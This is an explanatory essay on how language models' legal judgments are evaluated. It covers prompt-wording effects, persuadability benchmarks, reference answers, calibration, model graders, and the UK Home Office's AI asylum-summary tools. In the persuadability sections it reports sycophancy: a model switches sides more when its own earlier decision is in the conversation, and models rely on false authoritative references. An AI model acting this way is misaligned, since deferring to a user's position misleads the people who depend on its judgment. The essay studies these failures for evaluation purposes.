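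This result is less worrying for judges than it sounds. Asking whether someone disagrees that a customer is not covered would confuse many people, and no judge is likely to ask it that way. The "disagree" versions and the one that asked for agreement with a negative statement produced 53% of the answers that departed from a model's majority view, while the plain "yes or no" and "no or yes" versions together produced 8%. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, however, the models were unanimous on just 33% of the items.

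The choice of models also limits the result. Purushothama and colleagues mostly picked models with little training beyond the basic stages, because they wanted to test the claim that training on vast amounts of text is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the plain version. GPT-4, from 2023, was the most consistent. It gave the same judgment under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 disputes. Current models may well do better, but this experiment can't show by how much.

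Even a fixed wording can lead a model to focus on the wrong issue. One insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". An artist filled her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favored coverage. The question was how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". GPT-4 may have considered only whether a bathtub is an internal source and overlooked that the policy covers water, not paint.

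### Leading questions

A person can also influence a model's answer by suggesting one. In one *TriBench-Ko* item, models had to say whether a summary of a Korean Supreme Court ruling was accurate. The court had rejected a lower court's reasoning, and a second version of the prompt opened with a question suggesting that the lower court's judgment was more persuasive. This suggestion was irrelevant to the task, since the accuracy of a summary doesn't depend on which court had the better view.

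The benchmark counts a model as successful on an item only if it answers both versions correctly. The published scores are enough to calculate how often the two answers differed. GPT-5.4 answered both versions correctly on 84.0% of items, and 86.8% of all its answers were correct. The difference comes from items where it got one version right and the other wrong, since each of these counts as half correct in the average. Its answers therefore differed on about 2 × (86.8 − 84.0) = 5.6% of items. The same calculation gives about 19% for GPT-4o.

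When the prompt was identical, two runs of GPT-5.4 differed only 0.5% of the time and two runs of GPT-4o only 2%. Variation between runs is therefore far too small to explain the changes, unless the items in the two tests differed greatly in difficulty. These were questions about reading legal documents, most with definite answers, so a leading question could have more influence when a model has to decide a close case.

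A false reference that looks authoritative can have a similar effect. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that legal models tend to rely on such references even when they conflict with what the models learned in training, and that superficial formatting also affects the models. The tendency to rely on false references was stronger in larger models, perhaps because they follow instructions better.

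### Stronger and weaker advocates

An argument in court, unlike a leading question, is supposed to influence the judge. Each side has a right to a hearing, and a hearing is pointless if the judge can't be persuaded. But a judge who always sides with the more skillful lawyer is not deciding cases on their merits.

Suttle and Lillis measured how far models go in that direction. (A shorter version of their study appeared in April 2026.) They used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty other model configurations acted as judges, including some that used the same model with more or less reasoning. In each run, a judge received the facts, the legal issue and opposing arguments from two advocates.

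Because every advocate argued both sides equally often on average, a judge who ignored the arguments should let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability for two advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of trials between them. An advocate who wins 75% of the time gives a score of 0.25, and one who always wins gives 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored from 0.08 to 0.20, which means that the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and about 70% of the time. A judge who ignored the arguments would still score about 0.04 by luck, because each pair met only about 100 times, so the lowest scores represent a small effect.

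The table gives results for five of the judges. Its first column of figures comes from each judge's most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o.

| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Result changed when the order was reversed | Judge switched after hearing only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
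| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano has the lowest persuadability score in the first column but the worst results in the other two. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed its decision 58% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. When it was given only the arguments of the side it had previously decided against, it usually switched to that side. It seems to distinguish poorly between strong and weak arguments, so neither advocate gained much of an advantage. A low persuadability score is therefore a good sign only if the judge's decisions also change little in the other two tests.

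Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments affects results beyond the models' ordinary instability. Their evidence is convincing for Claude but not for Gemini. Without arguments, Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time and Gemini 92%. Two identical runs of Claude would therefore disagree at most about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), compared with 18% when the order changed. Two identical runs of Gemini could disagree up to 15% of the time, which is more than the 11% seen when the order changed. Rerunning the original prompts, with the arguments in the same order, would be a better comparison for all the judges.

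### A better argument or a better presentation

In Deleon's case, a lawyer could tell the judge that the same court had already treated similar conduct as restraint. That is a legal reason for a model to change its answer, whereas ending the prompt with "If not, what would you call it?" is not. An experimenter can separate the two effects by keeping the legal content fixed and changing only its presentation, or by doing the reverse.

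Suttle and Lillis had two versions of the same advocate argue against each other. One was given a summary of the arguments from the real appeal, and the other had to produce its own. The better-informed version won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. This suggests that content matters, though only one of the eight results was statistically significant. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the models acting as judges also favored stronger advocates more in American cases than in Irish ones. This would fit with models judging legal content and having learned more American law, but with only five cases per country, the difference could also come from the choice of cases.

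Other results are hard to explain by the content of the arguments. All the judges saw the same pairs of arguments, but the Qwen models tended to favor the side that made more separate points and Gemini 3 Pro the side that made fewer, so the two tendencies can't both reflect the merits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides 11% of the time when it received an opposing argument in a new conversation, but 55% of the time when the conversation also contained its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. The effect largely disappears when both sides argue, because the model then has no single user position to agree with.

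Sides that relied mainly on the text of a law also did better than sides that relied mainly on its purpose. This could reflect a bias toward literal readings, but Suttle and Lillis point out that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them. Purpose arguments would then do worse because they were made in weaker cases.

Testing directly whether the models favored better arguments would require an accepted measure of quality, and even lawyers don't agree on one. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the same one only 100 times, when guessing would have produced about 90 matches. Both graduates and the model judges rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them last. The model judges were apparently responding to something that the graduates did not value.

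Suttle and Lillis leave open how much influence a good advocate should have, which they consider a political question about how the justice system treats people who argue less well. A tenant who writes her own submission against a landlord's lawyer would have reason to worry about a model that rules for the stronger advocate 73% of the time. She might face the same disadvantage before a human judge, but nobody has yet tested experienced judges on these cases and arguments to provide a comparison.

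## Measuring accuracy when lawyers disagree

Scoring a model requires reference answers, and it is hard to say who should supply them if two law graduates can barely agree on which of two arguments is better. Early legal benchmarks mostly avoided this problem. *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that they scored models against fixed labels or answer keys, which works well when a question has one answer.

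### LegalBench

*LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), the best-known of these benchmarks, is now mainly of historical interest. It has 162 tasks, many designed by lawyers, from 36 sources. It sorts them partly by the steps American lawyers learn for analyzing a problem: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion.

In one example, a court must find the "principal place of business" of a company that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. Under a Supreme Court decision, that is the place from which the company's senior officers direct it. The conclusion is California, and the application is the explanation that the chief executive and the board are senior officers and work there. LegalBench treats these as separate skills, since a model can name the right state without being able to explain why.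 *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) found a similar gap in four models, which often failed to cite the governing provision when they answered correctly and often cited it when they were wrong.

Three LegalBench tasks require something close to the judgment needed to apply open-textured tests. In the first, the model decides whether evidence is hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement introduced to prove that what it asserts is true. If a witness heard a man shout "I am Napoleon", her testimony is hearsay as proof that he is Napoleon, but not as proof that he is deluded. In the second, on personal jurisdiction, the model decides whether a defendant's links to a state are strong enough for its courts to hear the case. In the third, it rates how distinctive a trademark is for its product. For example, "Apple" is generic for fruit but distinctive for computers. Each question has a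 single accepted answer, so a high score mainly shows that a model can handle cases the question writers considered clear.

These tasks are also a small part of the total. According to *Thomson* (2026), 118 of the 162 tasks involve interpreting texts, many of them contracts, and only 12 involve reaching a conclusion from facts and rules.

The overall *LegalBench* score no longer separates the leading models. In Vals AI's ranking of October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first of 151 models with 88.56%, and the model in twentieth place was less than three points behind. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 82.21%.

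Some individual tasks still show differences. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three models from 2026 on nine LegalBench tasks. These are the three they chose because the rules have several parts. (A "J.Crew blocker" is a loan term that stops a borrower from moving valuable assets out of its lenders' reach.)

| Task | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
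|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 47 | 74.5% | 83.0% | 85.1% |
| Personal jurisdiction | 25 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| J.Crew blocker | 27 | 59.3% | 96.3% | 92.6% |

The gap on personal jurisdiction amounts to one question, and the largest gap on hearsay amounts to five. The researchers also work for the company that makes the rule engine they tested against the models, so they had an interest in the models scoring low.

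The prompt can also cause a low score. On a task about promises not to sue, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 304 of 308 contract clauses when the prompt contained LegalBench's standard worked examples. Without the examples, its accuracy on half of those clauses rose from 53.9% to 92.9%.

### Five kinds of reference answer

When a question has no agreed answer, a benchmark's designers have to choose whose answer counts.

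| Reference answer | What agreement with it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Court outcome | Whether a model predicts what judges did | Whether the judges were right, and how close the case was |
| Expert majority | Whether a model reads the law as most of the experts did | The minority's reading |
| Expert rubric | Whether a written answer contains the points that experts listed | Good points that nobody listed |
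| Lay survey | Whether a model judges as ordinary people do | The law, wherever it departs from ordinary opinion |
| Formal solver | Whether a model follows fixed rules without a slip | The judgment that went into the rules |

Even court outcomes, which seem the most objective of the five, depend on which court's decision is used. At the European Court of Human Rights, a seven-judge Chamber hears most cases, and a few then go to a Grand Chamber of 17. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) discusses whether a Chamber judgment is the correct answer if the Grand Chamber never reviewed it, since the judgment is binding but the Grand Chamber might have decided otherwise. The study used only Grand Chamber decisions as its reference answers, which gives the labels more authority but leaves out most of the Court's work.

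Court outcomes can also be lopsided. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports that the Court found a violation in 89.8% of a standard set of 1,000 test cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would score 89.8%. Its tests of language models used 100 cases with a violation and 100 without, where the same program would score 50%. A balanced sample is a fairer test of whether a model can tell the two groups apart. But it doesn't resemble the Court's caseload, so a model whose probabilities suit the sample would underestimate how often the Court finds a violation.

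Another risk is that the text a model receives reveals the outcome. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) is about this kind of leak in benchmarks built from court registries.

Using the label that most experts chose avoids some of these problems, but the label doesn't show how large the majority was. In the French citation study, two experts disagreed on a third of the passages, and those passages still got one label each, like all the others.

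With a rubric, experts list in advance what a good answer must contain. Harvey, a legal AI company, uses rubrics that cover facts, conclusions, citations, structure and steps of analysis. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. On November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a test that uses Harvey's tasks, meeting 96.3% of the criteria but passing only 27.1% of the tasks. These figures are compatible because a model that met each criterion 96.3% of the time would pass a task with 35 independent criteria about 27% of the time (0.963³⁵).

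The all-or-nothing standard separates models well, with pass rates from 1.7% to 27.1%, but it makes mistakes in the rubric more serious. Harvey recently removed 17 criteria from the 120 tasks because no answer could meet them, and each had made its task impossible to pass. A rubric can also require one particular answer to an open question. If it required the conclusion that Kansas law applies to a car accident, a well-argued answer that Nebraska law applies would fail.

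Surveys of laypeople are suited to tests such as negligence, and solvers to material like the trade secret comparisons, where fixed rules have already settled the hard questions.

A reference answer can also be "unsettled." Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose labeling each legal claim by how well the cited authority supports it, with "unsettled" for claims on which authorities conflict or none controls. A model that tells a client the law is unsettled could then be correct. Experts may still disagree, though, about whether a question is unsettled.

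### Scoring the reasoning apart from the outcome

A model can predict a court's decision for bad reasons, or reason well and reach the opposite result. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) therefore scored reasoning and outcome separately. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the national law from recent freedom of expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The model had to write an assessment and decide whether the state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

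The Court decides these cases in the same four steps as complaints about assemblies: interference, lawfulness, legitimate aim and necessity. One prompt left out these steps. Another included an expert's description of them, and with a third, GPT-5.4 first worked out the steps from the Court's guide. Three senior law students compared the model's assessments with the Court's and rated each step from 1 to 5 for how comprehensive it was.

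| Prompt | Students' average rating | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps not described | 3.95 | 82% |
| Steps from an expert | 4.45 | 77% |
| Steps from the Court's guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| (Always answering "violation") | | 77% |

The expert's steps improved the reasoning but not the predictions. The results cover 22 cases, so the difference between 82% and 77% is a single case. Assessments that led to correct predictions had an average rating of 4.27, compared with 4.20 for those that led to wrong ones. Raina and colleagues conclude that measuring accuracy cannot replace judging the reasoning.

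The study is too small to rule out a modest link between the two, because GPT-5.4 made only four or five wrong predictions with each prompt. But the comparison with always answering "violation" shows that the 77% alone is no evidence that the model applied the legal test.

The ratings are also limited because they measure how closely the model followed the Court. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted the restriction partly because checking piles of photocopies would overburden the prison staff. GPT-5.4 missed this point and got a low mark for the balancing step. When given the expert's steps, it also got a low mark on lawfulness. It wrote that the facts strongly suggested an unlawful interference and then moved on, although an unlawful interference is already a violation. This reasoning is flawed, but the model also lacked information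 that the Court had. The Court treated the interference as lawful because the parties did not dispute the point, and the model never saw their submissions.

### Split votes as a measure of difficulty

The European Court also publishes how its judges voted, so researchers can study disagreement without hiring experts. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) collects the votes on 17,604 alleged violations. The judges split on only about 7% of them, and in many of those a single judge dissented.

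Xu and colleagues then trained LegalBERT, a language model far smaller and older than today's chatbots, to predict violations. Its average F1 score was 69% on unanimous votes and 54% on split ones, so cases that divided the judges were also harder for the model. Among the split votes, however, they detected no relation between how divided the judges were and how hard the case was for the model. The test set contained only 112 split votes, which may have been too few to reveal a relation.

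Judges' votes are a rough measure of how difficult a case is. Judges vote after discussing the case, and some who had doubts may join the majority. A split vote can also reflect things other than unclear law. Judges disagreed more when the accused state was a strong democracy and, in cases on inhuman treatment, when the applicant was vulnerable.

Researchers can also compare a model's probabilities with the judges' votes. If five of seven judges find a violation (71%) and the model gives a probability of 95%, the gap is 24 percentage points. LegalBERT's average gap on split votes was 41 points, and training it on vote shares instead of outcomes barely reduced this. Making all its probabilities less extreme reduced the gap on split votes to 28 points but raised it on unanimous votes from 25 to 37, because the adjustment lowered the model's confidence in every case without helping it identify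 which cases divide judges.

### Calibration when experts split two to one

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model reports 80% confidence on 100 answers, about 80 of them should be correct. A common measure that takes calibration into account is the Brier score, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) defines as the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the probability the model gives and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A model that is always certain and always right scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) notes. On average, a model gets its best score by reporting what it really believes, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

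That holds only if y records the right thing. Suppose two of three experts say a claimant's fear of persecution is well-founded, and the third says it isn't. One model gives 100% for yes, and another gives 67%, matching the experts' split.

| Model's answer | Score against the majority label | Average score against the three experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% yes | 0 | 0.33 |
| 67% yes | 0.11 | 0.22 |

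When two of three experts say yes, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.67 has a squared error of (0.67 − 1)² ≈ 0.11 against the majority label, which is worse than the 0 for a model that gives it a probability of 1. The ranking reverses when the models are scored against each expert individually. The first model's errors are then 0.11, 0.11 and 0.44, an average of 0.22, while the second model's are 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.33.

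In general, if a share q of the experts say yes, a model that gives probability p has an average score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the model's error, which is zero when p equals q. The second is the experts' disagreement, which no answer can remove. This second term is a quarter of the ambiguity score that Dong and colleagues use to compare legal texts.

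Plain accuracy penalizes a model more heavily for reflecting disagreement among lawyers. If two-thirds of lawyers answer yes, a model that matches this split by answering yes in two runs out of three scores 67% against the majority label, while a model that always answers yes scores 100%. A model that responds that competent lawyers disagree would be marked wrong every time.

This problem comes from the majority label, not the Brier score. The label changes the question to what most of these three experts think, and the best answer to that question is 100%. A test should therefore state what the probability refers to. The share of experts who say yes differs from the chance that a court will, since a court may have a settled practice that one of the experts rejects. Three experts are also a small sample. Even if 90% of all refugee lawyers would say yes, three lawyers drawn at random would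 split two to one 27% of the time.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that is right in 80% of cases and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to check. Resolution measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), one method of estimating confidence had among the lowest calibration errors but less than half the resolution of the best method.

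### Language models as graders

A probability is easy to score, but someone has to read a written judgment. Because experts are expensive, many researchers use a language model as the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's grades for written judgments with those of an official examining committee. Three models took the 2025 exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In one part, they had to write a judgment and needed 50 of 100 points to pass.

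| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave all three judgments a passing grade and barely distinguished the worst from the others. Its scores differed most from the committee's on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every model 0 of 30 points and GPT-4o gave every model 28. Their scores were much closer on style and language, and GPT-4o apparently gave the texts a lot of credit for looking like judgments. The committee had also found the texts convincing until it read them closely.

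Three judgments and one old grader can't establish how well models grade in general. The committee's grades may also contain errors. According to Karp and colleagues' account, the committee faulted Claude for naming one judge instead of three and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one, although both models had the same case.

Later studies found better agreement, though it depended on the material. In *LegalScope* (2026), a model's grades correlated strongly with those of two lawyers on public exams (0.91) but weakly on answers about real cases (0.31). When the researchers averaged the grades for each model tested, the correlation on real cases rose to 0.70. Automatic grading may therefore be adequate for ranking models but not for deciding whether a single answer is sound. The lawyers agreed only moderately with each other on the real cases, which limits how well any grader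 could match them.

Lawyers agree more when they have a detailed list of issues to check. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers scored 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini models ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. The grader the study examined most closely tended to give answers credit for issues they had missed or got wrong, and rarely denied credit for issues they had handled correctly.

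Model graders aren't always too lenient, so researchers can't correct the error simply by lowering their marks. In the human rights study, the model graders gave somewhat lower marks for comprehensiveness than the law students did. They also agreed with each other more than with the students, and Raina and colleagues concluded that the model graders were consistent but not valid. That conclusion may be too strong, because the students rated nearly everything 4 or 5 and agreed on exact marks about as often as they would have by chance, so no grader could have matched their average closely.

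Researchers can check a model's grading before they rely on it. For *PLawBench* (2026), three legal experts graded the answers to at least a tenth of the questions, and the researchers picked the model whose grades were closest to the experts' grades. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, includes three control answers for each case: the official solution, the official solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A model that gives a high mark to the solution to a different case is rewarding style. *GPBam* also pools the grades of several models, which can cancel out their individual biases but not an error they share.

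### Cases the model has already seen

Published judgments and old exams are probably in the training data, so a model may have memorized an answer without being able to work it out. Raina and colleagues noticed in early experiments that models had memorized cases, especially famous ones, so they used only judgments published from April 2025 onward. But GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, so it could include about half of these judgments. An older model would not have been trained on them, but its results would be weaker evidence about current models.

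Changing the names, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did with their split appeals, helps only if the model can't recognize a case from its facts.

On the Polish exam, GPT-4.1 with the researchers' search system correctly answered 88.4% of the multiple-choice questions from earlier exams, but only 74% of those from the 2025 exam, which the researchers had not seen in advance. Memorization could explain this drop, but the researchers had also tuned the search system on the earlier exams, and the committee told them that the exams differed in difficulty. Without search, where memorization should show most clearly, GPT-4.1's score fell only from 77.9% to 72%, a difference of about three questions on a 50-question exam.

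New questions are safer than old ones because the model can't have been trained on them, and the people who built the system around it can't have tuned the system to them.

### A test design

Suppose a city pays emergency grants to residents who "have lost their home through no fault of their own" and wants to know whether a model can screen the applications. A useful test would consist mostly of newly written pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact. For example, both cases in a pair might involve a tenant evicted for not paying rent, but in one her employer went bankrupt and stopped paying her, and in the other she gambled her wages away. The model would get credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly, so a model that approves everyone would get half the cases right but none of the pairs.

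Taranukhin and Shwartz apply the same method to a rule. Someone who loses a civil case in a US federal court normally has 30 days to appeal, but 60 if a federal agency is a party. If a model tells a person who lost against the Department of Veterans Affairs that she has 30 days, it is citing a real rule that doesn't apply to her. The test should also include pairs in which the changed fact is irrelevant, such as the tenant's favorite football team, to catch models that change their answer for no reason.

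Another group of cases should fit the words of the test but fall outside its purpose. For example, an applicant's landlord ends his lease, and he moves that afternoon into a villa he owns. He has lost his home through no fault of his own, but he doesn't need emergency help. Other cases should fit the purpose but not the words, such as a woman who still rents her flat but can't go back because a violent former partner has a key. Both kinds of case have a reference answer only if the city has stated the purpose of the grants or experts agree on it.

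At least five housing lawyers should decide each case separately and record their votes and reasons before discussing it. If they agree on a case, their decision becomes its label. If they remain divided, the case should stay in the test as part of a separate group, with the vote as the reference answer. For each divided case, the model estimates the probability that a housing lawyer would approve the application, and the Brier score measures how far that estimate is from each lawyer's vote.

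The model should run on every case perhaps 20 times, with the order of the possible answers reversed in half of the runs. The city should report how consistent the model's answers are separately from the probability the model gives, because a model can give the same answer every time to a question that divides experts.

Some applications should omit a decisive fact, such as why the tenant stopped paying rent, so that the right response is to ask for it. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose giving credit for asking, for narrowing an answer to what the law supports, and for declining to answer when appropriate, but not for a blanket refusal that withholds useful information. They tried their scheme only on 18 answers they had written themselves, so we don't yet know how well it works on answers from real models.

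The city should keep the cases private, record the exact model and date, and repeat the test regularly. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on 58 insurance scenarios rose from 96.6% in March 2026 to 100% in April, although the model's name had not changed. The difference of two scenarios could be chance, but a company can also update a model without telling its users.

Finally, the results should show false grants and false refusals separately. Suppose the lawyers agree on 150 cases, half of which deserve a grant. One model wrongly approves 15 applications, another wrongly refuses 15, and neither makes any other mistakes. Both are 90% accurate, but the first approves 20% of the people who don't qualify, while the second turns away 20% of those who do, some of whom may have nowhere to sleep. With 75 cases in each group, the margin of error on a 20% rate is about nine percentage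 points, so the city would need many more cases to distinguish it from a 15% rate.

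## Human review of a model's legal judgment

A test like the city's estimates how often a model errs, but an official can't use it to predict which of next week's applications the model will get wrong. Public bodies usually deal with this by having a person review the model's work and make the decision. How much that person can correct depends on the model's role.

A model can summarize the file, propose a finding on each element of the legal test, or propose the outcome. Summarizing leaves every legal judgment to the official, but the summary still determines which facts the official considers.

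The woman from a religious minority who fled a violent creditor had a weak claim because the police would have arrested him if she had asked. Suppose instead that on page 31 of a 50-page interview she says that she did ask, and that an officer sent her away with an insult about her religion. UNHCR accepts that the link to religion can lie in the state's reason for refusing protection, so her statement could establish both that the state failed to protect her and that it did so because of her religion. A summary could cover the debt, the threats and her fear but omit her account of the officer's refusal, and every sentence in it would still be true. An official who relied on that summary would apply the definition correctly to the facts he was given and refuse her claim.

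Errors in the other two roles are easier to notice than an omission, because they give the official something to question. If a model proposes "no link to religion" as a finding, he may wonder why and search the transcript. If it proposes refusing the claim, he can ask for reasons.

Under British law, an early omission is especially harmful to an asylum claim. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion written for the digital rights organization Open Rights Group, sets out the two steps that officials follow. They first decide, on the balance of probabilities, whether the applicant has a characteristic that could lead to persecution for one of the five reasons in the Refugee Convention, and whether she fears persecution because of it. If so, they then decide whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution, which is a lower standard. If the summary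 omits a fact that matters at the first step, the claim may never reach the second.

The opinion also cites 2024 research in which models handled the middle of a long text worse than its beginning and end, and missed things that a narrator only implied. Newer models may do better, but asylum interviews are long, and frightened people often imply things instead of stating them directly.

### The British trials

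The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools that the British interior ministry piloted in 2024. One summarizes the transcript of an asylum interview. The other is a chat-based search assistant that finds and summarizes the ministry's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Some officials used a tool and others worked without it, and all logged their own cases.

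| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The Home Office chose the participating units because they were available, and the officials reported the times themselves. It warns that the results give only an indication of what a full rollout would look like.

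The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the review time, so officials spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without a summary and about 49 with one. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the record. This is a little overstated, because a reader who already knows the outline of a story can get through the full version faster, and officials often return to a case some time after the interview. But 49 minutes is an average, and it could equally include some officials who read everything and others who only looked up a few passages.

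Specialists checked every summary before the pilot used it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and officials handled those cases in the ordinary way. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that the pilot could not test the human review that the tool depends on. If a share f of summaries is seriously flawed and officials notice a share c of the flawed ones, the share of cases decided on an undetected flawed summary is

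f × (1 − c).

If 9% of summaries are flawed, officials will miss the flaws in 4.5% of all summaries if they notice half of the flawed ones, and in 0.9% if they notice nine in ten. The pilot provided an estimate of the share of summaries that are flawed, but not of the share of flawed summaries that officials notice, because no official received a summary that the specialists had identified as flawed.

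The same precaution limits the finding that the summaries neither improved nor harmed decisions. Quality reviewers checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion in both groups, but all the decisions made with the tool used summaries that a specialist had checked and approved. Officials using the tool in ordinary work have no such guarantee.

The Home Office interviewed 11 officials to find out whether they relied too heavily on the summaries. None thought a summary had influenced a decision. But people are bad at recognizing what influences their decisions, as the judges in the war crimes experiment showed.

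The survey evidence is also limited. Only 26 officials answered the first survey about the summaries, and the Home Office discarded the second because just six replied. The 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries therefore seem to be six people, and the 42% who thought the summaries contained the right amount of information seem to be eleven. In both the survey and the interviews, officials complained that the summaries did not indicate where in the transcript a statement came from, so anyone who doubted a statement had to search for it. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

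### A legal challenge and the ministry's answer

Open Rights Group's legal opinion argues that the Home Office's use of the tools is probably unlawful. British courts require officials to consider everything material to an asylum claim. If an official relies on a summary that omits a material fact, the decision may be unlawful even if nobody acted in bad faith. The opinion also argues that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the tools and show them the summaries. These are arguments by lawyers instructed by a campaigning organization, not a court ruling.

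The opinion finds a tension in the ministry's position. If officials must read the whole transcript carefully enough to check the summary, it is hard to see how the summary saves time. If they don't, a flawed summary can decide a claim. The lawyers propose a tool that only indexes the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture. An index can also miss a passage, but it directs officials to the applicant's own words.

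The opinion is less convincing on the quality check. The lawyers assume the Home Office compared how many claims had the same outcome in each group, but the Home Office's wording suggests it used a better measure, how many decisions passed a quality review. Still, neither measure counts the material facts that the summaries left out, which the lawyers think the Home Office should have measured.

Ministers reply that the tools cannot decide anything. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum* that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that regular quality checks test whether they considered every document. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says a spokesperson repeated in October 2026 that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools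 only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The inspector of borders and immigration had asked the campaigners for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

In the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that officials don't have to check the tools' output against the source. This does not contradict the minister, because an official can read a summary and then the transcript, as the rules require, without comparing the two. After reading the summary, the official may already have a story in mind and may overlook a remark in the transcript that doesn't fit it.

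### What happened after the rollout

The Home Office gave the policy search tool to all asylum officials in July 2025, and the summary tool went live on April 27, 2026. Specialists now check a sample of the summaries, and nobody removes flawed ones in advance any more. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 45 of the 203 summaries sampled up to July (22%) failed a first check. A second review covered 56 summaries, and 30 of them failed, which is 15% of the 203.

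Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* concludes that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. That may well be right, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In the later check, according to the Home Office description Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if a specialist finds it useless for getting an overview of the case or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. The specialist also scores relevance, meaning whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make it fail. The later check could therefore pass a summary that omits the police officer's insult, as long as everything in it is accurate and it gives a useful overview.

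The campaigners also criticize the sample for covering only about 0.3% of cases, which they calculate by dividing 203 by an estimated 70,000 cases for April to July. The tool went live only at the end of April, so three months' cases, or about 53,000, is probably closer, which makes the share 0.4%. The small share doesn't make the sample a worse measure of the error rate, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size. A sample of 203 summaries gives a margin of error of about five or six percentage points whether it comes from 5,000 cases or 50,000.

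The sample catches very few of the errors. If 15% of 53,000 summaries were unfit for use, there were nearly 8,000 bad ones, and the second review found 30. Officials had to catch the rest. They can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which according to Illingworth received seven reports in four months. Officials may have noticed many more, since most people don't bother to report a problem they have already fixed, but nothing in the published record shows that they did.

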